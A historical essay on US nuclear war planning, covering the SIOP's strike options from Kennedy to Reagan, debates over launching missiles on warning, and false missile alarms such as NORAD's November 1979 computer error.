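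In September 1961, Kennedy received a briefing on the plan, published as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets and kept 3,729 installations. They grouped these under 1,060 aim points, because one weapon could often destroy several neighbouring installations. The first bombs would fall on the outer air defences, and later bombers would fly in through the gaps. Planners timed the arrivals so that no crew would fly into another crew's explosion.

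Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how planners prepared each bomber's mission when they revised the plan in 1962. They chose an aim point, studied the defences and drew a route, then estimated the chance of success, allowing for breakdowns, weather and enemy fire. If the chance was too low, they changed the route or gave the target to another aircraft. The plan included 1,712 aircraft as well as missiles, and this stage lasted from January to April. The commands then wrote detailed flight plans, and a computer checked the timings for clashes. The whole revision took about eight months.

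Strikes had to be ready in advance mainly because of the size of the force, and less because of the short warning time. No staff could have prepared them in a month, let alone in the half-hour that a missile warning leaves. Twining's remark about communications adds another reason, which is that crews who already have their targets need only a very short order.

### The first SIOP

The first SIOP took effect in April 1961. Its fourteen options differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. Option 1 used the 1,004 bombers and missiles that could launch immediately, carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 14, which required at least fourteen hours of preparation, used 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

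In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union (54 percent of the population) and about 104 million in China (16 percent). Burr writes that Poland, which had Soviet air-defence sites, would have suffered more than 2.6 million casualties. The writer Fred Kaplan, working from Navy papers, found a higher estimate of 285 million dead in the Soviet Union and China. The planners probably underestimated the deaths, because they treated blast as the main effect of a nuclear weapon and largely ignored the fires it would start.

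The plan needed so many weapons partly because planners wanted a 90 percent probability of severe damage to important military targets. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told McNamara that a 70 percent requirement would halve the force and a 99 percent requirement would double it. His figures follow if each weapon has an independent probability *p* of destroying a target, so that the target survives *n* weapons with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Moving from 90 to 99 percent cuts the permitted chance of survival from one in ten to one in a hundred, which takes twice as many weapons. Under these rules, planners would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with a single 22-kiloton bomb.

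Nobody at the Pentagon was responsible for asking whether the country needed this much destruction. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, also headed the joint planning staff in Omaha, Nebraska, and the staff found a use for every weapon the services supplied. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited in November 1960. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* described the emerging plan as a refinement and expansion of Strategic Air Command's earlier plans. Eisenhower confided to an aide that the numbers frightened the devil out of him, but he had already approved the method, and he left office two months later.

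### Shoup's objection

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, saw a chart showing that the attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. In Kaplan's account, he asked Power whether the plan could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because "it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it was not their war was not a good plan.

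Kaplan reconstructed the exchange from interviews, so the wording may not be exact, but Shoup put the objection in writing in February 1961. He complained that the plan treated the communist countries as a single list of targets and asked for a reliable way to withhold strikes. The Nautilus Institute (2015) confirms that the first SIOP had no provision for attacking the Soviet Union without also attacking China.

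Power had a practical point, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained to Kennedy. Later bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the defences in their way, and nobody could rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out. Weapons held back might not survive to be used later. Kennedy could spare targets in Eastern Europe, apart from air defences, and could in principle order his forces not to attack cities directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" if he used only part of the plan.

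They also doubted that Soviet leaders would notice any restraint. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were near cities, and fallout would kill millions of people either way. Finally, they argued that a long list of options would only cause confusion after an all-out attack had disrupted communications. This was a serious argument for having few options, but it does not explain why a war with the Soviet Union had to include strikes on China.

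### McNamara's five options

The plan appalled McNamara, according to the National Security Archive (2007), and in October 1961 new instructions required the planners to divide the targets into three groups: nuclear forces, other military forces outside cities, and military and industrial targets in cities. A president could choose among five combinations, some for striking first and others for replying after a warning. He could also exempt China or any of the Soviet Union's allies. The new plan took effect in August 1962.

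Planners still chose the aim points, the weapons for each and the level of damage. When two options needed the same forces, their instructions told them to favour the fifth option, which attacked all three groups after a warning, so they prepared this reply, the largest, with the most care. The instructions gave the lowest priority to the most restrained reply, an attack on nuclear forces alone. Lemnitzer, who had succeeded Twining, doubted that anyone would ever use it.

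By 1971, the pre-planned strike options no longer included the most restrained response. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) lists the five options available that year.

| Option in 1971 | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | Nuclear forces outside cities, high command | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
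| Strike first | All of these, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate | All of these, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliate | Nuclear and other military forces outside cities, high command | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The largest option used only about a third more weapons than the smallest, and one insider called the 1962 plan "five choices for massive retaliation". The strike would destroy Moscow's command centres unless the president asked to exempt them so that someone would be left to negotiate with. Strategic Air Command's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action in the plan, presumably by combining the options with the exemptions and the readiness of the forces.

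More options would have meant more work, since an aircraft might need a different target under each one. The permanent planning staff had 186 positions and got no extra people for the 1962 revision, so its members worked longer days.

### Nixon and NSDM-242

Richard Nixon was first briefed on the plan a week after he took office in January 1969. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were startled by the size of the options and thought no opponent would believe a threat to use them. Kissinger spent five years trying to get smaller options. After Kissinger visited Omaha in March 1970, General Bruce Holloway, the head of Strategic Air Command, reported that the briefers had deliberately avoided certain aspects of the plan.

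In National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), signed in January 1974, Nixon directed the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of limited strike options. A president could use these to show both resolve and restraint, and to try to end a war before it spread to cities. Until then, according to a memorandum on the directive published by the State Department, no president had given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. The Joint Chiefs had developed the only national options themselves.

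In April James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, turned the directive into instructions for planners. He gave detailed requirements for the large attacks, which had to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy. He was much vaguer about the limited options. A general on the Joint Staff had already warned Kissinger that expanding the options could take up to two years, and the revised SIOP of early 1976 contained no limited strikes. A memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection mentions a list of approved limited strikes, so some existed by the Carter years, apparently outside the main plan.

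The command system was another obstacle, and better staff work could not fix it. A study for Kissinger found that American command centres were good at executing a preplanned attack but were not robust enough to run a limited nuclear war. A president who fires a few weapons and waits for the reply needs working communications and a surviving command post for hours or days, whereas ordering the whole plan requires them only once.

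### Carter, Reagan and the planners in Omaha

William Odom, a military adviser in Jimmy Carter's White House, wanted to stop relying on prepared options because nobody could foresee the war in which a president would need them. He proposed a staff to plan attacks during the fighting, so that a president could see the results of one strike before ordering the next.

Carter only partly moved away from pre-planned attacks. Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which he signed in July 1980, kept the pre-planned options and added smaller sub-options, as well as options for conflicts with countries such as North Korea. It also included options for firing vulnerable missiles on warning, a capability added the year before. Carter told the military to keep a reserve of its most survivable weapons and to build up the ability to design new attacks at short notice, so that the president could eventually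 ask for an attack that had not been planned in advance.

In 1981, Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), which distinguished pre-planned options from "immediate" ones for targets that appeared during a war, such as troop formations. A president could spare political and economic targets so that Soviet leaders still had something to lose and a reason to settle. Reagan also set a more ambitious goal for the outcome of a war. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, the text of the directive, states that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if deterrence fails.

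The planners in Omaha followed these directives loosely at best, so Carter and Reagan did not have the choices that the directives they signed were meant to give them. Burr writes that the supposedly limited options were all large-scale, and that attacks designed to spare cities would have destroyed them. Civilian officials took years to find this out. They gained some control in the mid-1980s but did not review the whole plan thoroughly until after the Cold War. Burr acknowledges that the records are still secret, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the planners' resistance and how much to the difficulty of using nuclear weapons near a city without destroying it.

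### What the president saw

No president could have read the SIOP during an attack, so the military aide who carries the football has a summary of it. William Gulley, who ran the White House Military Office in the 1970s, described the summary in a 1980 memoir as a 75-page loose-leaf book printed in black and red. Robert Patterson, who carried the football for Bill Clinton, later compared the list of options to the breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain.

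Presidents had little practice with it. Gulley wrote that new presidents in his time had at most one briefing on the contents, given before they took office and among dozens of other briefings. Nixon took part in an exercise in May 1969, while flying home from Florida in the airborne command post, and Burr thinks he probably practised with the SIOP options. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the exercise was "pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions about the deaths. In a large exercise in March 1982, a former secretary of state played the president while Reagan watched part of it.

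### Choice or pressure?

Schlesinger made the best-known case for prepared options in his 1974 report to Congress. He argued that a president facing a limited Soviet attack needed choices "other than suicide or surrender" (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, 2006). Kissinger similarly feared that a president with no plan short of an all-out attack would be paralysed in a crisis. Later administrations of both parties kept the framework. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) credits it with setting the direction of American policy ever since.

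Without a menu of pre-planned strike options, a president would still have the weapons but no usable way to order a small attack.

Bruce Blair and General Lee Butler objected to presenting such a menu to a president during an alarm. Butler would have given the briefing himself as head of Strategic Air Command from 1991 and then of its successor, STRATCOM, until 1994. He later said that the military had never really accepted riding out an attack, and had built a procedure that pushed the president towards launching before the first warheads landed. Blair argued much the same about the one-minute briefing in his timeline. The president can always choose to do nothing, but the briefing does not prepare the president for that choice, and waiting could remove some of the options if the attack destroys missiles in their silos.

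Defenders can reply that a president remains free to refuse. No president has ever received this briefing during what looked like a real attack, so Blair and Butler were predicting how one would react. Their prediction deserves some weight because both men knew the procedures firsthand, but a frightened president might still ignore the strike options and wait.

The planners' influence on the result does not depend on that prediction. Suppose that a president in 1980 had chosen an option that spared cities. Years earlier, planners in Omaha had classified a headquarters on the edge of a city as a military target, required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to it, and assigned it several large warheads to reach that figure. Those warheads would have burned the city even though the president had lawfully ordered it spared and the crews had followed the order exactly.

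An extra hour to deliberate would not have helped this president, because he could not have discovered the problem from the list of strike options. Carter's officials had spent years on nuclear targeting and did not know about it. Someone with authority over the planners had to review the targets in peacetime. Butler did so when he took command in 1991 and removed most of them.

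## The adoption of launch on warning, 1958–1981

The options Carter approved in 1980 included some for firing land-based missiles on warning. Twenty years earlier, officials advising Eisenhower had doubted that the United States would ever fire missiles that way. The government has not disclosed when planners first thought they could do it, and Blair suspects that the capability grew gradually. Engineers built faster missiles and better sensors, partly for other purposes. Missile crews practised launching on warning, and some years later planners added a special option for it to the war plan.

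### Bombers that could turn back

In 1958 Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control for Strategic Air Command's bombers. According to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001), the country's leaders could send up the bombers, carrying their nuclear weapons, when a warning came. The crews would fly to waiting points in the Arctic, near Soviet territory, and circle there. They had to fly home unless they then received an order to attack.

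A doubtful warning was enough to justify launching the bombers, because taking off only got them away from their bases. The decision to go to war came later, and the bombers returned if nobody made it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so firing one on a false alarm would start a war.

Officials were debating launch on warning before the United States had many missiles. In May 1958 Robert Fearey, at the State Department, considered a request from Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, for an agreed way of consulting before either country retaliated. Fearey thought that if sensors detected an attack "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. He assumed that a launch at that stage would be possible. Vice-Admiral J. H. Sides, who ran the Pentagon's weapons evaluation group, was less confident. According to a 1959 newspaper report, *U.S.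 Confidence In Attacking Strength*, he said that the risk of a false alarm might force the country to ignore its warning systems and absorb the first strike.

In June 1959 Eisenhower heard the opposite view from Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of his science advisers. *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (Wiesner 1959) summarized the advisers' conclusions about warning systems and missile defence. Wiesner doubted that anyone could shoot down missiles, but thought infrared sensors could detect a Soviet attack early enough for the United States to fire its own missiles before the attack destroyed them.

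A year later Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected to a similar idea for Europe. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, wanted a new missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning, but he also emphasized how well it would survive an attack. Smith asked why missiles that could survive an attack needed to react instantly. He had no general objection to deciding in advance, since he had supported predelegation to Strategic Air Command in 1957.

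In July 1960 the National Security Council's planning board, on which Smith sat, set out the problem for the council in *U.S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960). The paper estimated that new radars would soon give fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack, and that satellites might later extend this to twenty-five. Fifteen minutes was enough to get the alert bombers off the ground, but the board doubted that even twenty-five would be enough to alert the right officials, for them to be sure the attack was real, and for their decision to reach the forces.

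The board also had an objection that more time would not have removed. It said it was "essential" not to fire missiles in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way, and it doubted that any warning system could give enough confidence before bombs had gone off. It recommended dispersing the missiles, moving some around and putting others in hardened sites, so that the president could wait and enough missiles would still survive. It also wanted a reliable bomb alarm, a network of detectors that would report nuclear explosions near the bases.

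The board saw that a bomb alarm could also trigger a response if the government had been destroyed. Under what it called an a priori response doctrine, subordinate commanders might launch the surviving missiles once more than a set number of bases had been hit. However, the board advised against relying on such a rule alone, because no one could foresee every way a nuclear war might begin. If the Soviet Union had held back some of its missiles, for instance, the United States might also want to keep some in reserve and use them as a threat to end the war. The board was willing to consider predelegation after confirmed explosions but resisted firing missiles on sensor data alone.

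### From fifteen minutes to nearly thirty

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* recounts that the Air Force formally asked for three northern radar sites in June 1955. The government authorized them in 1958 as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The first two stations were at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. *Memorandum From Boggs to Holders of NSC 60131* explained in 1960 that the third, in Britain, had to cover launches from the south-western Soviet Union against the eastern United States. These radars could not see over the horizon, so they would pick up a missile only about halfway through its flight.

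A satellite can detect the launch itself. The United States tried to launch its first Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS) satellite, but the rocket's second stage failed and the satellite fell into the Atlantic, Time reported. Early-warning satellites entered service only in the early 1970s, as the Defense Support Program. They gave nearly thirty minutes' warning of an attack by intercontinental missiles.

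Missiles were also becoming faster to launch. The first American intercontinental missiles burned liquid fuel and took up to fifteen minutes to launch, which could have used up all the warning time BMEWS provided. Minuteman burned solid fuel and could leave its silo within seconds of an order. In October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen could launch in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert, but that special safety conditions meant a launch would take hours for the time being. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he was wrong about the delay, and the missiles could have been launched immediately.

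The Air Force wanted this speed for attacking as well as escaping. Its planners classed about 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations as "time-urgent", meaning American missiles had to hit them before the Soviet forces there could take off or fire. Some missiles would fail, so planners assigned an average of 1.67 Minutemen to each target, or about 1,000 in all. In 1964 Zuckert asked for 1,200 because he expected satellites to find more targets, but McNamara kept the number at 1,000.

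A fast missile was therefore useful to a president who meant to strike first, and the first SIOP included options for doing so. But striking first required evidence of a coming Soviet attack before any missile had left the ground, and nobody could count on having it. The next earliest option was to fire on warning. This needed the same fast missiles, and military planners disliked waiting to be hit. The short warning time explains why a missile had to launch quickly to escape an attack, but not why the Air Force wanted to hit Soviet bases within minutes.

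### McNamara's refusal

In November 1961 McNamara told Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, and send the order. He said it would even be enough to launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. Burr doubts this would have worked in practice, because crews had to fuel the cumbersome Atlas before launching it.

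McNamara apparently had no intention of adopting launch on warning. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the development of Air Force weapons, once argued to him that MIDAS would make it possible. Jack Ruina, who was at the meeting, later told an interviewer that McNamara was furious. McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning as long as he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that meant building 10,000 Minutemen. This account depends on Ruina's memory, but McNamara's decisions are consistent with it. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS because it was expensive, it duplicated other warning systems, and hardened silos made early warning less important.

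Silos could not protect the missiles indefinitely. The National Security Council paper had estimated that the Soviet Union would need 33 of the missiles available in January 1960 to be 90 percent sure of hitting a hardened target with enough blast pressure. It would need eight of those expected in mid-1963, and perhaps four of those possible later in the decade. Most of the change came from better accuracy. The board assumed that half the warheads would land within three nautical miles of the target in 1960, and within one by the late 1960s.

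By 1968 Strategic Air Command was also worried about a "pindown" attack, in which warheads from Soviet submarines would explode high above the Minuteman fields so that any missile launched would fly into the radiation. Warheads from the Soviet Union would arrive later and destroy the silos. The command's planners thought launching on warning was the best military response but politically unacceptable. They hoped new warning systems and faster procedures for reaching the president would make it acceptable, and they listed the safety rules and crew checklists that would have to change.

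### How sure is sure enough?

In the spring of 1969 opponents of missile defence, among them Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested that the United States could protect its missiles by firing them on warning instead. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, wrote a rebuttal for Kissinger to use with newspaper columnists. In the *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning*, dated 1 May, Lynn called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible" and gave the classified figures behind his opinion:

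- Half of the first reports from the over-the-horizon radars, which bounced radio signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. After ten more minutes of processing, a tenth still were.
- BMEWS produced 40 to 50 false reports a year, and did not cover all of China.
- The new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year.

One false alarm a year was a great improvement. Whether it was good enough depends on what a president would lose by launching on a false warning, compared with waiting during a real attack.

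Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real. If the president launches and the warning is false, the country suffers an added loss *F*, because it has started a nuclear war. If he waits and the warning is real, it suffers an added loss *M*. Launching has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *M* is the value of having the silo missiles in addition to the submarines and any bombers that had taken off. If the president waits, the United States loses only the part of its retaliatory force that the attack destroys. *M* excludes the rest of the attack's harm because launching does not stop the incoming warheads.

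Suppose that *F* is 100 and *M* is 5. The threshold is then 100/105, so the president should be about 95 percent sure before launching. If the silo missiles matter less and *M* is 1, the threshold rises to 99 percent. It falls to 50 percent only if losing those missiles would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

The threshold is much lower for bombers. Sending them up on a false alarm uses fuel, carries some risk of an accident and may alarm Soviet leaders. If that makes *F* equal to 1, with *M* still at 5, the threshold is about 17 percent. A doubtful warning can therefore justify launching bombers, which can be called back, but not missiles. The air-defence weapons of the 1950s had a low threshold for another reason, since shooting down a bomber could save the city it was about to attack.

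It is hard to be 95 percent confident in a missile warning because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack in an ordinary year is one in a thousand, and a warning satellite produces one false alarm a year. Over a thousand years there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so an alarm with no other evidence would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. To reach 95 percent, false alarms would have to be twenty times rarer than attacks, or about one every 20,000 years. In a severe crisis an attack is much more likely, so the system could reach 95 percent with more frequent false alarms.

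A second sensor helps a great deal. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the government's arms control agency, called the probability of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". Lynn's figures allow a rough check. If BMEWS gave 45 false reports a year at random times, one of them would follow a false satellite alarm within fifteen minutes about once in 800 years. In the example, that is still slightly more common than a real attack, so the president would be less than 50 percent sure that the attack was real.

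This calculation is probably too pessimistic about random faults, which seldom look like a massive attack, and too optimistic about human error. In November 1979, a NORAD computer reported a simulated attack to the command posts as a real one. Having several sensors does not protect against a mistake made where their reports are combined.

The McDonnell Douglas analysts also argued that a serious attack would hit bomber bases and command centres in its first few minutes, so nuclear weapons would explode on American territory before any Minuteman could be launched. If so, a president could wait for those explosions and launch under attack in the strict sense, with far less risk of a mistake. But he would have to be alive and in contact after an attack on the command centres.

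### The case from deterrence

The action threshold applies once a warning has come in, and it takes the chance of an attack as given. Supporters of launch on warning can reply that the posture makes an attack less likely, because Soviet planners who expected to hit empty silos would have had much less reason to attack. If launch on warning prevented a nuclear war, it would save the cities as well as the missiles, and *M* does not include that benefit.

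The comparison then has to cover years instead of minutes. Suppose the posture lowers the yearly chance of an attack from *a* to *b*, and creates a yearly chance *e* of launching by mistake. If *L* is the total loss from an attack, the posture is worth having when (*a* − *b*)*L* is greater than *eF*. (This ignores the missiles it would save in an attack that came anyway.) If a war that starts by mistake is about as bad as one that starts with an attack, *L* and *F* cancel out, and the posture is worth having when it prevents more wars than it starts. Nobody knows either number, so officials argued about them indirectly.

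In January 1971, Frank Perez, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that the Soviet Union would see that the United States could launch its Minuteman missiles before they were hit, and would be less tempted to strike first. If it attacked anyway, he suggested launching 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities. He made clear that he was not advocating launch on warning. He also believed, far too optimistically, that a new radar would show with "absolute certainty" how big an attack was and where it was going.

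In May 1971 Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was then helping to negotiate arms limits with Moscow, wrote to Kissinger that a *capability* to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on Minuteman risky and unattractive. He was less keen on a *doctrine* of doing so. K. Wayne Smith, who ran programme analysis for Kissinger, replied that in a crisis the posture might encourage either side to act hastily.

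Brown's distinction matters because the deterrent has to work before the attack. By the time the president sees an alarm, either the attack is real and deterrence has failed, or the alarm is false. Either way, he faces the one-off choice again, with a threshold of perhaps 95 percent. A government can therefore want its enemy to expect a launch on warning but want its own president to wait.

Paul Nitze, a veteran Cold War hawk on the same negotiating team, feared that the United States would not remain free to choose. In October 1970 he called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But the Soviet Union might soon put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles, and Nitze saw only three ways to deal with the threat to Minuteman: prepare to strike first, launch on warning or move the missiles to sea. He thought the United States might be forced into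 launching on warning if an attack on the silos even seemed theoretically possible.

By 1969 some Soviet officials seem to have expected a launch on warning. That September Georgy Arbatov, who ran a Moscow institute on the United States and Canada, told one of Kissinger's aides that either side would empty its silos at once if it received warning of an attack. In April 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a similar remark. Gerard Smith, by then his American counterpart, asked whether governments should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, was annoyed and told an American general that, as a military man, the American ought to know the answer.

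Smith admitted that Soviet uncertainty had some deterrent value and might even help him bargain. But he thought it more dangerous to leave Moscow mistaken about American policy, so he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had said he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

American crews were already practising launch on warning while diplomats and analysts were still discussing it as something the United States might adopt. Blair recalls rehearsing it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and says the whole force and command system operated on that timing.

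### Could it have worked?

The McDonnell Douglas study cast doubt on whether the Minutemen could escape at all. According to the study, the Pentagon needed four minutes to format and send a launch order, and the crews needed another eleven to decode it, check it and fire. The Air Force allowed that long so that no crew would launch before the slowest had finished preparing. Even if the president decided instantly, the first missile would leave about nineteen minutes after the attack began, while Soviet submarine missiles flying on low paths could be over the silos in ten to twelve minutes.

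Blair disputes the eleven-minute figure and says crews in his time needed at most three minutes. Carl Builder and colleagues similarly estimated in a 1975 RAND report that the missiles could reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Pindown would also have been difficult for the Soviet Union. Twenty minutes of it would have required 600 submarine missiles waiting within 100 miles of the American coast, on assumptions that the McDonnell Douglas analysts called fairly reckless for a Soviet planner.

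Getting a decision was probably harder than preparing the order and firing the missiles. The McDonnell Douglas analysts wrote that in a surprise attack it might take hours just to assemble the country's leaders and establish who was in charge. A Pentagon review panel had concluded in 1970 that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way until someone had confirmed nuclear explosions. Ten years earlier, the Planning Board had raised the same problem.

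The system might deter an attack even if it did not work. The McDonnell Douglas analysts pointed out that a Soviet planner would not know the details of American delays and would probably judge them from those in his own system. Builder and his colleagues likewise wanted the United States to develop the technical means for their deterrent value, without announcing a policy. They did not think saving the silo missiles was worth relying on a launch.

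President Gerald Ford's advisers discussed launch on warning at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Kissinger said that Minuteman missiles launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, objected that the posture was "accident prone". Kissinger answered that the command system could ensure that missiles never left without presidential authority. That safeguard would not prevent a president who believed a false alarm from ordering a launch.

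Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders preferred to keep Moscow guessing. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". The Air Force wanted to stage a demonstration by launching a test Minuteman from California in response to a signal from a warning satellite, but Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled it.

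The United States was already running some of the risks of launch on warning while its leaders declined to say whether it was their policy. Such ambiguity appears to offer deterrence without a commitment to launch, but unless it is a bluff, the missiles have to be ready, the crews have to train, and someone has to be able to present the option to the president within minutes.

### The option enters the war plan

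Pentagon analysts reviewed launch on warning again in 1978. By then officials usually called it "launch under attack", though they still meant firing before any warhead had landed. The analysts agreed that the option might strengthen deterrence but rejected relying on it to keep the missile force effective. They wrote that although a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

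They also found that the United States could not rely on launch under attack unless authority could pass quickly to a surviving, well-briefed successor when communications with the president failed. Eisenhower's predelegation would not have solved this problem, because it required confirmation that a nuclear attack had occurred. A government that depended on launching before impact would have had to give someone other than the president the power to start a nuclear war based on sensor data.

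A separate targeting study, directed by Leon Sloss, recommended a special option that would use only land-based missiles to hit a broad range of military targets and command centres while trying to spare civilians. Harold Brown, now Carter's secretary of defense, accepted such an option as an interim measure until the missiles were less vulnerable. He instructed that it be ready in 1981 or 1982, but the SIOP included a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles from 1 October 1979, in the version called SIOP-5D. The Joint Chiefs soon added "launch under attack" to their dictionary, with a definition that did not require a confirmed explosion.

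Odom had been complaining about American war planning for months. In *The Targeting Study Desired Outcomes* (1979), he compared it to the planning of 1914, with one big, irreversible war plan that could not serve any conceivable aim. On 3 October, two days after the new option took effect, a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon woke him at four in the morning (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Five days later he urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to have the option withdrawn, giving his reasons in a memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (White House, 1979).

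His first reason was that the warning system was not good enough to show that the missiles were under attack, and that an enemy would probably try to disable it. The targets would be Soviet silos that were already empty and some conventional forces, and he could not see what hitting them would achieve apart from a major Soviet response. The early launch could also spoil a larger attack ordered a few minutes later, because its explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed, an effect called fratricide. Finally, news of the option might leak and look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior.

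Odom's points about targets and fratricide affect the action threshold as much as his complaint about the sensors does. *M* is what the country loses by leaving its missiles in their silos. If the missiles would only have hit empty silos, the country loses very little by waiting, and the president should be more certain before firing. If firing them early would have ruined a later and more useful strike, the country might lose nothing by waiting. In that case, the option was hard to justify even with a perfect warning system, except as a way of worrying Soviet planners who did not know its targets.

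Nobody acted on his advice. The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles, because Strategic Air Command had persuaded Brown that Minuteman missiles alone could not do enough damage.

The Soviet Union was also moving toward launch on warning, though the evidence is thin. Soviet planners had considered it by about 1970, when their warning systems were still too poor to support it. In the late 1970s American intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair argues that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, denies that the Soviet Union ever had such a posture. Some of its missiles,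 such as the SS-18, were in silos hard enough to withstand nearby explosions, and he says crews could launch two and a half to three minutes after a strike. A country with such missiles could wait for proof of an attack and still fire quickly.

American commanders had less time than the new option required. A mid-1981 Pentagon study of an attack on forces already on high alert found that only three and a half minutes might pass between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on the command system. The study concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures would let commanders assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, and that the chance of completing a launch under attack was "extremely low".

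Reagan signed NSDD-13 on 19 October 1981 (Reagan Library, *NSDD-13*, 2011). The directive kept the policy of not relying on an "irrevocable" launch on warning, but it also required the military to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do. The launch-under-attack option stayed in the war plan. The directive was much more definite about bombers, which had to be ready to take off on warning because they could be recalled.

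## False warnings and who stopped them, 1979–1995

NORAD's computers falsely reported a full-scale Soviet missile attack less than six weeks after the launch-under-attack option entered the American war plan. Officers recognized the error within minutes, as they did with another computer error the following June. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false satellite warning, and in 1995 a false alarm in Russia reached the president. Contemporary documents describe the two American cases in detail, but most accounts of the other two depend on later interviews and public statements.

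False signals were routine, but of the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted between January 1979 and June 1980, only four led to a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. The alarm that woke Odom in October 1979 came from a radar that took a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. In March 1980 Soviet troops in training really did fire four missiles from the Kuril Islands. The possible paths of one of them took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The other two alarms were the computer errors of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, but a memorandum written that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning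 of a Missile Attack* (1980), has the alarm ending at a lower level.)

### Exercise data, 9 November 1979

The November alarm began when a simulated Soviet attack, part of a software test on NORAD's new warning computers, got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the cause was more complicated, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test site.

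The National Security Archive later reported that the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed Harold Brown's explanation to Brzezinski and recommended that Carter read it. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because some sensors reported to them directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none.

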